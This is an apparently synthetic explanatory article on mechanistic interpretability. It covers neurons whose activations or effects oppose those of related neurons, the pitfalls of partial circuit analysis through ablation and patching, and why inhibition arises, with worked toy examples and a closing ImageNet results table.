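# Interpreting neurons with opposite-sign responses, and the limits of partial circuit analysis

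## What the sign of a neuron means, and what a circuit is

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which takes in many numbers and gives out one. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, so no engineer decides what a particular neuron will do. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into components, describing what each one does, and testing the description. A description has to cover both what activates a component and what its activation changes later in the network.

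Researchers usually name a neuron after whatever increases its activation, so a neuron that activates on dog snouts is called a snout neuron. But some neurons become less active when a concept appears while related neurons become more active, and some push the output away from the answer that the rest of the network favours. An opposite-sign neuron is one whose response, output or effect is opposite in direction to that of a named comparison group, such as the other neurons active on the same task. These neurons are easy to misinterpret because a minus sign can enter at several places between input and output. Two minus signs cancel, so a researcher who finds only one of them will report the wrong sign for the neuron's effect.

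### Reading, writing and the residual stream

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small numerical case. Three neurons in one layer have activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.666. One of its neighbours has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its weighted sum is about −3.02. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. It then goes through a nonlinearity, a fixed function without which a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear step. The traditional choice is the rectified linear unit:

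ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves positive inputs such as 0.666 unchanged and turns negative inputs such as −3.02 into zero, so a ReLU neuron's output is always positive or zero. Its weights can still have either sign. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight connecting them is positive, and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Most language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the stream is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added to it, and that it does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" by taking a linear projection of the stream and "writes" by adding a vector back. Whatever a layer adds stays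 in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

A transformer neuron therefore has a read vector, a nonlinearity and a write vector. Call the stream x, the read vector w_in and the write vector w_out. The dot product w_in·x is large and positive when the stream points along w_in, and negative when it points the other way. The neuron applies its nonlinearity f to that number and adds the result, times w_out, to the stream:

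contribution = f(w_in·x) w_out

Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons have read and write vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that these neurons delete what they detect. Later work calls them depletion neurons.

Neurons sit in layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate with layers of attention heads. Heads copy information from one token's position to another's. Like neurons, they add vectors to the residual stream, so *Weight Patching* (2026) treats a head and a single neuron as the same kind of unit. Much of the best evidence on components that push against the answer comes from heads.

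At the end, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The model then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each component's write adds an amount to each logit, as long as the rescaling factor stays fixed. We can therefore ask which tokens' logits a neuron's write vector raises and which it lowers.

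### Neurons that go below zero

Most recent language models have given up ReLU for smoother functions. A common one is SiLU, also known as Swish:

SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

SiLU(z) is nearly z for large positive z and nearly zero for very negative z. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27. A related function, GELU, has a similar dip.

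Much interpretability work has ignored this shallow dip. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. The study selected about 1% of the neurons in each layer, those with unusually shaped pre-activation distributions, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. Accuracy on grammar tests dropped sharply. The same change to randomly chosen neurons produced no such drop, which indicates that the selected neurons' negative pre-activations help the models handle grammar.

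Gated neurons can go much further below zero. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use the design called SwiGLU. Each neuron in it has two read vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector, and contributes

SiLU(w_gate·x) (w_in·x) w_out

where x is now the stream after a normalising step. The number in front of w_out is the neuron's activation. Nothing stops its second factor from being large and negative:

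| w_gate·x | w_in·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

In the second row, the neuron subtracts almost six times its write vector from the stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron of this sort in the model OLMo-7B. Its write vector points away from the word "when", so it promotes "when" if its activation is negative. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron most positively would miss the cases in which it promotes the word.

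Gerstner and Schütze also point out a symmetry. Reverse the signs of both w_in and w_out, and the two minus signs cancel:

SiLU(w_gate·x) (−w_in·x) (−w_out) = SiLU(w_gate·x) (w_in·x) w_out

The neuron's contribution is identical on every possible input, yet every activation anyone records from it has changed sign. One could do this to half the neurons in a model and get a second model that behaves exactly like the first, in which half of the "falling" neurons now rise. So the statement that a gated neuron goes negative on French text, taken alone, carries no information about what the neuron does to French text. One needs the activation together with the write vector, since the product of the two is what survives the flip. (Reversing w_gate is a different matter. SiLU(−z) is not −SiLU(z), so that change would alter the neuron. Plain ReLU neurons have no such symmetry either.)

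### Four kinds of sign

"Negative neuron" can mean at least four things, and a neuron can be negative in one of them and positive in the next.

Activation sign is whether the activation is above or below zero on a given input.

A neuron's response sign is whether its activation rises or falls when a given concept is present. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in the context of an input if adding the concept to that input, with everything else unchanged, lowers the neuron's activation. Their example is a dog-breed classifier, whose evidence for "Irish setter" can include the lack of other breeds' snouts. The response sign can easily differ from the sign of the activation itself, since an activation that drops from 1 to 0.2 has fallen but is still positive.

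A neuron's write sign is whether the output it adds to the residual stream points towards or away from a given direction or word. For a gated neuron, this depends on the activation as well as on w_out.

A neuron's effect sign is whether its activity, through all its paths, raises or lowers a chosen measure of behaviour. The sign can change with the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". Suppose a component subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has appeared twice. It is suppressive when measured by the "John" logit, which it lowers by 1, and irrelevant when measured by the "Mary" logit, which it doesn't change. It is helpful when measured by the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, which it raises by 1 and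 which is the measure Heimersheim and Nanda trust most.

"Opposite" is also relative to what a neuron is compared with. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced two mirrored pathways through the image classifier InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, but both excite a later neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way. A right-facing neuron therefore has the opposite sign when compared with the left-facing pathway, but not when compared with everything that excites the later neuron.

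### Circuits, ablation and patching

The two dog-head pathways and the neuron where they meet are an example of a circuit. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of neurons (or combinations of neurons) and the weights that connect them. In work on language models, the parts are more often whole attention heads and MLP layers, and a circuit is identified for a particular task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a circuit as a subgraph "alleged" to implement a behaviour. The qualifier is useful because a circuit is a proposed explanation, which researchers then test for faithfulness (whether it reproduces the full model's behaviour) and completeness (whether it contains everything the model uses).

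Partial circuit analysis means inferring what a component does from only some of its inputs, its paths, the later components it interacts with, or the contexts in which it is active. Nearly all analysis is partial to some degree, because a large model has too many paths to trace. This becomes a problem when the omitted part has the opposite sign from the part studied.

The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's activation with another value, run the rest of the model, and measure how the output changes. They mostly replace it with zero (zero ablation), its average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation). Zero is simple but arbitrary, since a component may never be near zero in normal running, and forcing it there can push the model into states it never otherwise enters. Miller and colleagues note that the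 mean and resampled values remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. If all the inputs are English sentences, whatever the component contributes to handling English stays in place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output measure and the reference set of inputs as choices that change the outcome but that authors often leave unstated.

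Activation patching is a more targeted version. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation overwritten by its saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The test does not detect components that only encode that the text is English, or that a place name should come next, because the two prompts share those features. Resample ablation also overwrites an activation with its value from another input, and Miller and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

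Both experiments let the change spread through every later layer, so they measure the total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect of changing a component from one value to another as the resulting change in the output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value, so that only what the component itself writes to the residual stream can matter. The indirect effect is the remainder, which travels through later components. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures the direct effect by running the model normally and then, at the very end, subtracting the head's output from the residual stream and adding the ablated output instead. In a transformer, only components at the final token position can have a direct effect on the next word, because information from earlier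 positions has to pass through an attention head first.

Papers use different names for the effect that patching measures. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses patching to estimate the total effect, while *Circuit Compositions* (2024) says that patching measures the "indirect effect". The latter usage comes from mediation analysis, where the component is itself the mediator between input and output.

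Researchers use path patching to separate one route from another. It changes what a component sends to one chosen recipient and leaves its other recipients alone. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching of A gives the same result in both cases, and only path patching tells them apart.

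### A two-path example

Three short equations are enough to show how a correct measurement of one path gives a neuron the wrong sign. Let x stand for a concept, 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present. The network has two neurons and an output:

n = ReLU(1 − x)

m = ReLU(2 − 2n)

y = 0.5n + m

| | Concept absent (x = 0) | Concept present (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 0 |
| m | 0 | 2 |
| y | 0.5 | 2 |

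The concept switches n off. Neuron n has a positive weight, 0.5, into the output, so switching it off changes y by −0.5 along the direct path. But n was also keeping m at zero. With n off, m rises to 2 and changes y by +2. The total effect is +1.5, and the output goes from 0.5 to 2.

A researcher who knows about n and its weight into the output, but has not found m, would naturally but wrongly conclude that the concept counts against y. The researcher's measurements are accurate, since n does support y directly and the concept does silence n. But n mainly inhibits m in this network, and the concept raises y by lifting that inhibition. In the vocabulary above, n has a positive or zero activation, a negative response to the concept, a positive write towards y and a negative effect on y.

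*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses a diagram of the same shape, with one arrow from A to B and a second route through C, to introduce the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. When these two effects have opposite signs, statisticians call it inconsistent mediation. *Sense of purpose and internet gaming disorder symptoms among college students*, a psychology paper, reports an example. A sense of purpose was associated with fewer symptoms, both overall and through self-control, but the remaining direct coefficient was slightly positive. The paper warns against reading that coefficient as evidence that purpose makes symptoms worse.

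Would ablating n have saved the researcher? It depends on the replacement value and on the input. If both inputs are equally common, the average of n is 0.5, and the output after each kind of ablation is:

| | No ablation | Zero | Mean | Resampled from the other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Concept present | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The researcher might naturally collect only inputs that contain the concept. Zero ablation has no effect on these inputs because n is already at zero, so n looks irrelevant. Mean and resample ablation raise n from 0 to 0.5 or 1 on the same inputs, and y falls, which means that n's activity hurts y. A researcher who overlooks the increase in n could conclude the opposite, because a fall in output after ablation usually suggests that the component was helping. Interpreting the sign of an ablation result therefore requires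 knowing which way the ablation moved the activation.

Even after finding m, we need to know how strongly n suppresses it to determine how the concept affects y. If m is instead ReLU(k − kn), where k sets the strength of this suppression, the concept changes y by k − 0.5. The direct path alone gives the wrong sign when k is 2, and the right sign but too large an effect when k is 0.3. When k is exactly 0.5, the two paths cancel and the concept has no effect on y, even though both neurons respond to it and write to the output.

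Real models show gaps of this kind. McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct and total effects on the top-scoring next word, across 1,209 factual prompts, in a Chinchilla-type language model with 7 billion parameters. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since ablating a layer should also break whatever depends on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures were only weakly related. This was partly because late MLP layers lowered the top-scoring word's score, and lowered it less when the attention layers promoting that word were ablated.

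## Why networks have neurons of opposite sign: theory and hand-built examples

The two-path network above shows that an opposite-sign neuron can exist, but not why training would produce one. Training changes weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A neuron whose activation falls, or whose effect opposes that of other neurons, can lower the loss in at least four ways, each with an example small enough to check by hand.

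### A rectifier keeps half of a signed quantity

A ReLU neuron that reads x gives zero for −1 and −5 alike, so a network that needs both halves of x has to spend two neurons on it. The smallest example is the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 3, the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0. If x is −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3. The second neuron falls as x rises, so it has the opposite response sign to the first. Yet the two don't compete, because both raise the output. Change the plus sign between them to a minus and the pair gives back x itself:

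x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The second neuron now also writes against the output. Its activation on every input is unchanged, so you can't tell from its activations alone which of the two networks it belongs to.

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, found pairs of this kind in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its first layer consists of filters, small patterns of weights that slide across the image. For each filter, the researchers looked for the other filter that pointed most nearly the opposite way. The matches were much closer to exact opposites than they would be among random filters, though the effect faded in deeper layers. When the researchers replaced ReLU with a function that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for every filter, the pairs vanished, which is good evidence that ReLU had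 caused them. The new function also reduced errors with half the parameters. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, a network that used it had an average error rate of 9.4% with 0.7 million parameters, against 10.2% for a ReLU network with 1.4 million.

This argument is weaker for the gated neurons in many current language models, whose activations can go negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation, since the neuron adds its write vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. The two features usually don't respond to opposite inputs, like x and −x. When strongly active, the neuron responds roughly to the sum of its two read vectors if its activation is positive and to their difference if it is negative, and these directions are nearly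 at right angles. One neuron in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) responds with opposite signs to inputs that are hardly opposites in meaning. Its activation is 2.76 on code full of comparison operators and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence about a long delay, which begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city".

The tools researchers use can also create such pairs. Many researchers study a model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Most versions allow only zero or positive feature values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that this rule splits a single signed concept, such as male versus female, into two features. When they dropped the rule, one feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *Sign-Aware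 Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the split doubles the number of dictionary entries for every such concept. A pair of opposed features may therefore come from the autoencoder and be no evidence of how the model itself divides the work.

### "This but not that"

If every weight in a network is zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can't lower any neuron in the first layer, so it can't lower any neuron in later layers or the output either. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, use this fact to prove that such a network cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present and 0 otherwise. The output would have to rise from 0 to 1 when the first input appears, then fall back to 0 when the second joins it. Whatever the network's size, its output is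 off by at least 0.5 for at least one combination of inputs. Biases, the constants that many networks add to a neuron's weighted sum, don't help because they are the same for every input.

A single negative output weight removes the obstacle:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With one input present, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so y is 1. With both present, they give 2 and 1, so y is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The second neuron detects when both inputs are present and cancels the first neuron's contribution to y. Without it, the network would output 2 in that case instead of the correct 0.

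The theorem doesn't cover SiLU or GELU, which decrease over part of their range, and it doesn't establish how much inhibition a network needs. *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proves a related result for networks whose neurons communicate in pulses. Some tasks require at least two negative weights, but for one broad family of tasks the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of input pulses. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found that slightly over half the weights were negative in every ImageNet-trained classifier they examined, which is far more than the need for some inhibition can explain.

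Hesse and colleagues apply the idea of "this but not that" to a single neuron. With f for the neuron's activation and C for whether the concept is present (1) or absent (0), their condition for an encoded absence in the context of an input x is

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

Their construction has two ingredients. One is a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept. This isn't enough by itself, because ReLU(−c) is zero whether c is 0 or 1. So the neuron also needs a source of positive drive, something that holds it above zero so that the concept can pull it down. The drive can come from a bias (the neuron n in the two-path example had a bias of 1), from an average over the previous layer, or from another concept. If another concept a supplies it, the neuron is ReLU(a − c):

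| a | c | ReLU(a − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding c lowers the activation only if a is present, which is why the definition mentions context. A researcher who tested c only on inputs without a would see no effect and might leave c out of the neuron's description.

Hesse and colleagues mention another construction that doesn't use a negative weight. Some layers rescale their activations, so that when some activations rise, the others fall. If a concept excites every neuron in such a layer except one, that neuron's activation falls, and a search for negative weights would miss the effect.

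Their hand-built network imitates a motion detector in the fruit fly, where rightward motion excites certain neurons and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, and the inhibition lets the fly tell this apart from plain rightward motion. The network takes in two successive video frames. Its first layer has one channel for left-to-right motion and one for right-to-left motion. The first output gives these channels weights of 1 and −1, and the second output gives them 0.5 each. If each channel has a value of 1 when its motion is present, the outputs are:

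| Motion in the clip | First output (1, −1) | Second output (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both directions | 0 | 1 |

Because Hesse and colleagues had chosen the weights, they knew the correct explanation and could check whether standard methods would find it. They tried Integrated Gradients, which divides an output among the pixels of the input, and they looked at the image patches that activated each output most. Both methods explained the second output correctly. For the first output, both identified the left-to-right motion but missed the inhibiting right-to-left motion. Integrated Gradients missed it because the clip had only left-to-right motion, so there were no right-to-left pixels that could receive a negative share. The image patches didn't show it because the patches that activate the output most are those without the inhibiting motion. The inhibition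 appeared when the researchers explained the first output on the two-way clip, and when they looked at the patches that activated it least.

Training can produce the same construction. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether an image of scattered coloured pixels included a green one. In the trained network, the "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. Less expectedly, red pixels inhibited the "green" output, although they carry no information about whether a green pixel is present. So a researcher can correctly identify an encoded absence that the task did not require.

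### Cancelling interference

A layer with 100 dimensions can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more features than that because most features are absent from most inputs. Researchers call this superposition. Superposition causes interference because the directions overlap, so one feature's presence makes others look partly present.

For a small example, let the directions for two features, a and b, lie 60 degrees apart. Reading along a's direction gives a + 0.5b. If b is present alone, the reading is 0.5, which is a false alarm. A neuron that reads along b's direction can cancel it:

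corrected a = (a + 0.5b) − ReLU(b + 0.5a − 0.5)

With b alone, this gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With a alone, it gives 1 − 0 = 1. With both present, it gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, when the right answer is 1. The method works as long as a and b rarely occur together. Here b inhibits a to correct a storage problem, even though the two features may be unrelated in the world.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues found a version of this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022). They trained small networks to compute absolute values with too few neurons, for instance 40 neurons for 100 features, when the two-neuron method needs 200. In one network, some neurons served two features unequally, with input weights such as 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, such a neuron has an activation of 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is right, and 4 to the second,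 which is badly wrong. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output in exactly this case. This pushes the output below zero, but a final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the overshoot does little harm.

Hamblin and colleagues then examined how crowding changes the pattern of excitation and inhibition. They trained networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers with 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden units, where 12 is enough for an exact answer. They tested each network on inputs in which one number was 1 or −1 and the rest were 0. For each output, they summed the hidden units' positive and negative contributions separately to get two attributions. In a grid of inputs against outputs, the diagonal matches each number with its own absolute value, and everything off the diagonal should be zero.

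With 12 units, each number excited its own output and had no effect on the others. As the number of units fell, the off-diagonal attributions grew and included both excitation and inhibition. The networks still got these inputs right, because excitation exceeded inhibition only on the diagonal. Their errors grew when several numbers were non-zero at once, as expected from the a and b example.

### Log loss punishes overconfidence

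Language models train on log loss: the loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Consider an answer that turns out to be right 70% of the time. For simplicity, let there be only one alternative. The loss in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) depends on the probability the model states:

| Stated probability | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
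|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The average loss is lowest when the stated probability matches the true rate. Suppose the rest of the network gives 90% to an answer that is correct 70% of the time. A component that subtracts 1.35 from that answer's logit lowers its probability to 70% and reduces the average loss by 0.15 nats, even though the answer is the one most likely to be correct.

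The component raises the loss by 0.25 nats when the model's answer is right, which is 70% of the time, and lowers it by 1.10 nats when the answer is wrong. A researcher who studies only prompts that the model answers correctly, as in many circuit studies, will see only the increases in loss.

The benefit also depends on the rest of the network being overconfident. If the answer is right 95% of the time, the same component raises the average loss from 0.22 to 0.40. It isn't obvious why a network would need a separate component for this, since training could instead weaken whatever promotes the answer too strongly. A separate suppressor makes more sense if the overconfidence occurs only in certain recognisable situations.

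Some components do suppress likely answers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small that lower the scores of the names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) offers three theories of why such heads form. One is the log-loss argument. Another is that they undo indiscriminate copying by earlier heads. The third is that they counteract a tendency to repeat the current word, which arises in models that use the same matrix to read words in and to score words at the end. This third theory can't be a full explanation, because suppressing heads also appear in models with separate matrices.

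The evidence for the log-loss theory is less clear than it looks. *Copy Suppression* reports that removing one head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. Taken literally, this would mean that the head had been adding confidence, but the paper also suggests that such heads reduce it. The result should carry little weight until someone determines whether the head raises or lowers confidence.

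### From a possible reason to a particular neuron

These arguments show that an opposite-sign neuron can be useful, but not which reason applies to a given neuron in a trained network. Hamblin and colleagues use the example of a banana detector that must not respond to duck bills. If the detector has a negative weight from a duck-bill feature, that is probably because duck bills look like bananas, but the weight might instead cancel interference between two features that merely overlap in storage. In both cases, a picture of a duck excites and inhibits the detector at once, and the two effects cancel.

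Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with networks that compute XOR for six pairs of inputs. In the version with enough hidden units, a pair with both members present excites its output through an "or" unit and inhibits it through an "and" unit. The task requires this inhibition, but the attributions look like the off-diagonal ones in the crowded absolute-value networks, where crowding causes the inhibition. XOR networks with too few units also had large off-diagonal attributions. We can tell the two kinds apart in a toy network because we already know what it is supposed to compute, which we don't know for a trained image classifier.

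They propose a partial test for interference, which should affect many features at once and so make the same images appear repeatedly. For each of n features, they collect the m images with the largest attributions, then divide the number of distinct images by nm. The score is 1 if no two features share an image, and 1/n if they all share the same ones. In the classifier InceptionV1, the score fell in deeper layers, as they had predicted. But the score describes a group of features, so it can't classify a single weight as interference. Features might also share images without interference, since a picture of a dog's face can be relevant to many dog-related features.

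The size of a weight doesn't show whether it is "real" or due to interference, either. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, describes a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions in which the two kinds of weight overlap in size. The note considers two ways to define the difference. The first compares each weight with its ideal value without superposition, and the second tests whether removing the weight increases the loss. A weight that cancels interference would probably count as interference under the first definition, because a network without superposition wouldn't need it, but as real under the second, because removing it would increase the loss.

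A component's present function may also differ from the reason it formed. The head in *Copy Suppression* lowers the scores of words related to one earlier in the text, such as "prison" after "prisons", as well as exact repeats. According to the paper, this behaviour may have appeared only after the head had formed for some other reason. Testing this would require examining copies of the model saved during training.

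## Evidence from what a neuron responds to

To find out what a neuron in a trained network does, researchers usually start by recording its activation on many inputs and naming it after the inputs that activated it most.

Nearly every common tool for interpreting image models focuses on what activates a neuron strongly, as Hamblin and colleagues point out. The simplest method sorts a large set of images by activation and keeps the top few. Feature visualisation makes an image by changing the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Saliency maps mark the part of an image that contributed most to a high activation. Even circuit studies tend to label the neurons in a circuit by their top images.

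### What the top of the list leaves out

The neuron ReLU(a) and the "a but not c" neuron from the previous section, ReLU(a − c), can have identical lists of top-activating images, all with a lot of a and no c. A researcher who works only from these lists will then give both neurons the same name.

Looking at the bottom of the list doesn't help much if the recorded activations come after ReLU. Here is the second neuron on four images:

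| Image contains | a | c | Pre-activation (a − c) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only c | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

After ReLU, the neuron has the same value for the last three images. The pre-activation separates the image with only c from the rest, but it is still the same for an image with nothing relevant in it and an image in which c has cancelled a. Hesse and colleagues raise this problem about a method by Oikarinen and Weng (2024), which explains a neuron over its full range of activations. In ReLU networks, that method uses the values after ReLU, so it can't distinguish an inhibiting concept from an irrelevant one.

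The gated neurons of current language models don't clip their negative activations, so the most negative examples in a ranked list matter as much as the most positive ones. One neuron described earlier responds positively to code and, more strongly, negatively to a sentence about a long delay. A list of only its highest activations would include the code and omit the sentence. Since the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, a label based only on the positive examples describes an arbitrary half of the neuron's behavior. The natural remedy is to collect and describe the positive and negative examples separately.

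Activations in the middle of the range can matter too. Imagine a neuron with an activation of 10 on twenty inputs and 0.5 on ten thousand others. The top twenty inputs account for 200 out of 5,200, or about 4%, of the neuron's total output. A list of those twenty would look the same whether or not the other ten thousand inputs existed.

### Can people guess what inhibits a feature?

Researchers can sometimes infer what inhibits a neuron from what excites it, without examining the inputs that give its lowest values. In the first layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, the images that inhibit a feature most are roughly colour-reversed versions of the ones that excite it most. For example, a feature that responds most strongly to orange above black has its lowest values on black above orange.

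Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people could make this inference in an early, a middle and a late layer, with 48 participants and 15 features per layer. The features were directions picked out by a clustering algorithm rather than single neurons, because earlier research had found such directions easy for people to interpret. In each trial, a participant saw six images that strongly excited a feature, then nine more: another image that excited the feature, the image in the dataset that inhibited it most, and seven distractors with only a modest effect. The participant tried to pick the exciting image first and the inhibiting one second, and then learned the right answers.

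People were good at picking the exciting image in all three layers, but they were significantly better at picking the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001). Deeper in the network, a description of what excites a feature gives people little idea of what inhibits it, so researchers have to examine the inhibiting images separately.

Hamblin and colleagues also doubt that a neuron's most inhibiting image matters much to the network's computation. ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to zero, so making one more negative doesn't lower the training loss. Which image gets the lowest value may be a side effect of weights that serve some other purpose. For example, one InceptionV1 unit has its lowest values on smooth, blurry patterns, but that doesn't show that its negative weights are there to produce large negative values for blur.

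### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Inhibition changes a ReLU neuron's output when something else would otherwise have switched the neuron on, as in the last row of the table above, where the image contains both a and c. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "maximally tense" and propose using them to study inhibition.

Since a tense image can have the same pre-activation as a blank one, finding it requires splitting the pre-activation into parts. Take a feature f and the activations h₁, h₂, … of an earlier layer. The contribution of each earlier neuron is its activation times the slope of f with respect to it:

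sᵢ = hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ

The total excitation E⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, and the total inhibition E⁻ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. For the neuron in the table, E⁺ and E⁻ are both 2 for the image with both concepts and both 0 for the image with neither.

The split makes sense only if the contributions add up to roughly the value they are supposed to explain. The researchers checked this for 20 class scores in several image classifiers. The sums correlated almost perfectly with the scores when calculated from most of the hidden layers, but much less well when calculated from pixels. The correlation also dropped in networks with batch normalisation, a rescaling step that many image models use.

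Hamblin and colleagues applied the split between excitation and inhibition to a unit in InceptionV1 that other researchers had already studied closely as a detector of curves in one orientation. Images with high excitation and little inhibition showed such curves, and images with high inhibition and little excitation showed curves in the opposing orientation. Plain patches of colour caused almost none of either. The tense images, which had high excitation and high inhibition, came in two sorts. In some, an exciting curve and an inhibiting curve sat in different places, which is easy to understand. In others, the same spot both excited and inhibited the unit, so a heat map highlighted one region for both. For these, Hamblin and colleagues generated two new pictures from each image, one exaggerating the exciting contributions and the other the inhibiting ones. Across 20 units in each of five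 layers, the first kind of picture raised the unit's activation and the second lowered it.

Storing many features in few neurons also produces simultaneous excitation and inhibition, as in the toy networks in the previous section. In deep layers, some images were among the 100 with the largest attributions for at least 15 of the 20 sampled features. These images tended to show one obvious subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues suspect that interference is the cause. Whatever the cause, an image that produces strong opposing responses across most of a layer is poor evidence about the function of any one neuron.

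### Looking for inhibition in trained classifiers

Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which exposed the inhibition in their hand-built motion detector. The first is to run feature visualisation in reverse, searching for the input that minimises the neuron's pre-activation. The second, which they call non-target attribution, is to explain a class score on images of other classes. For example, one could compute the saliency map for the "Irish setter" score on a photo of a spaniel, whose snout can then count as evidence against that class.

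To test the first remedy, they took three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier (a channel is one filter applied across the whole image), they found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the channel again. The patches were random, or came from the parts of the dataset that activated the channel most or least. These are the average activations for the two convolutional networks:

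| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

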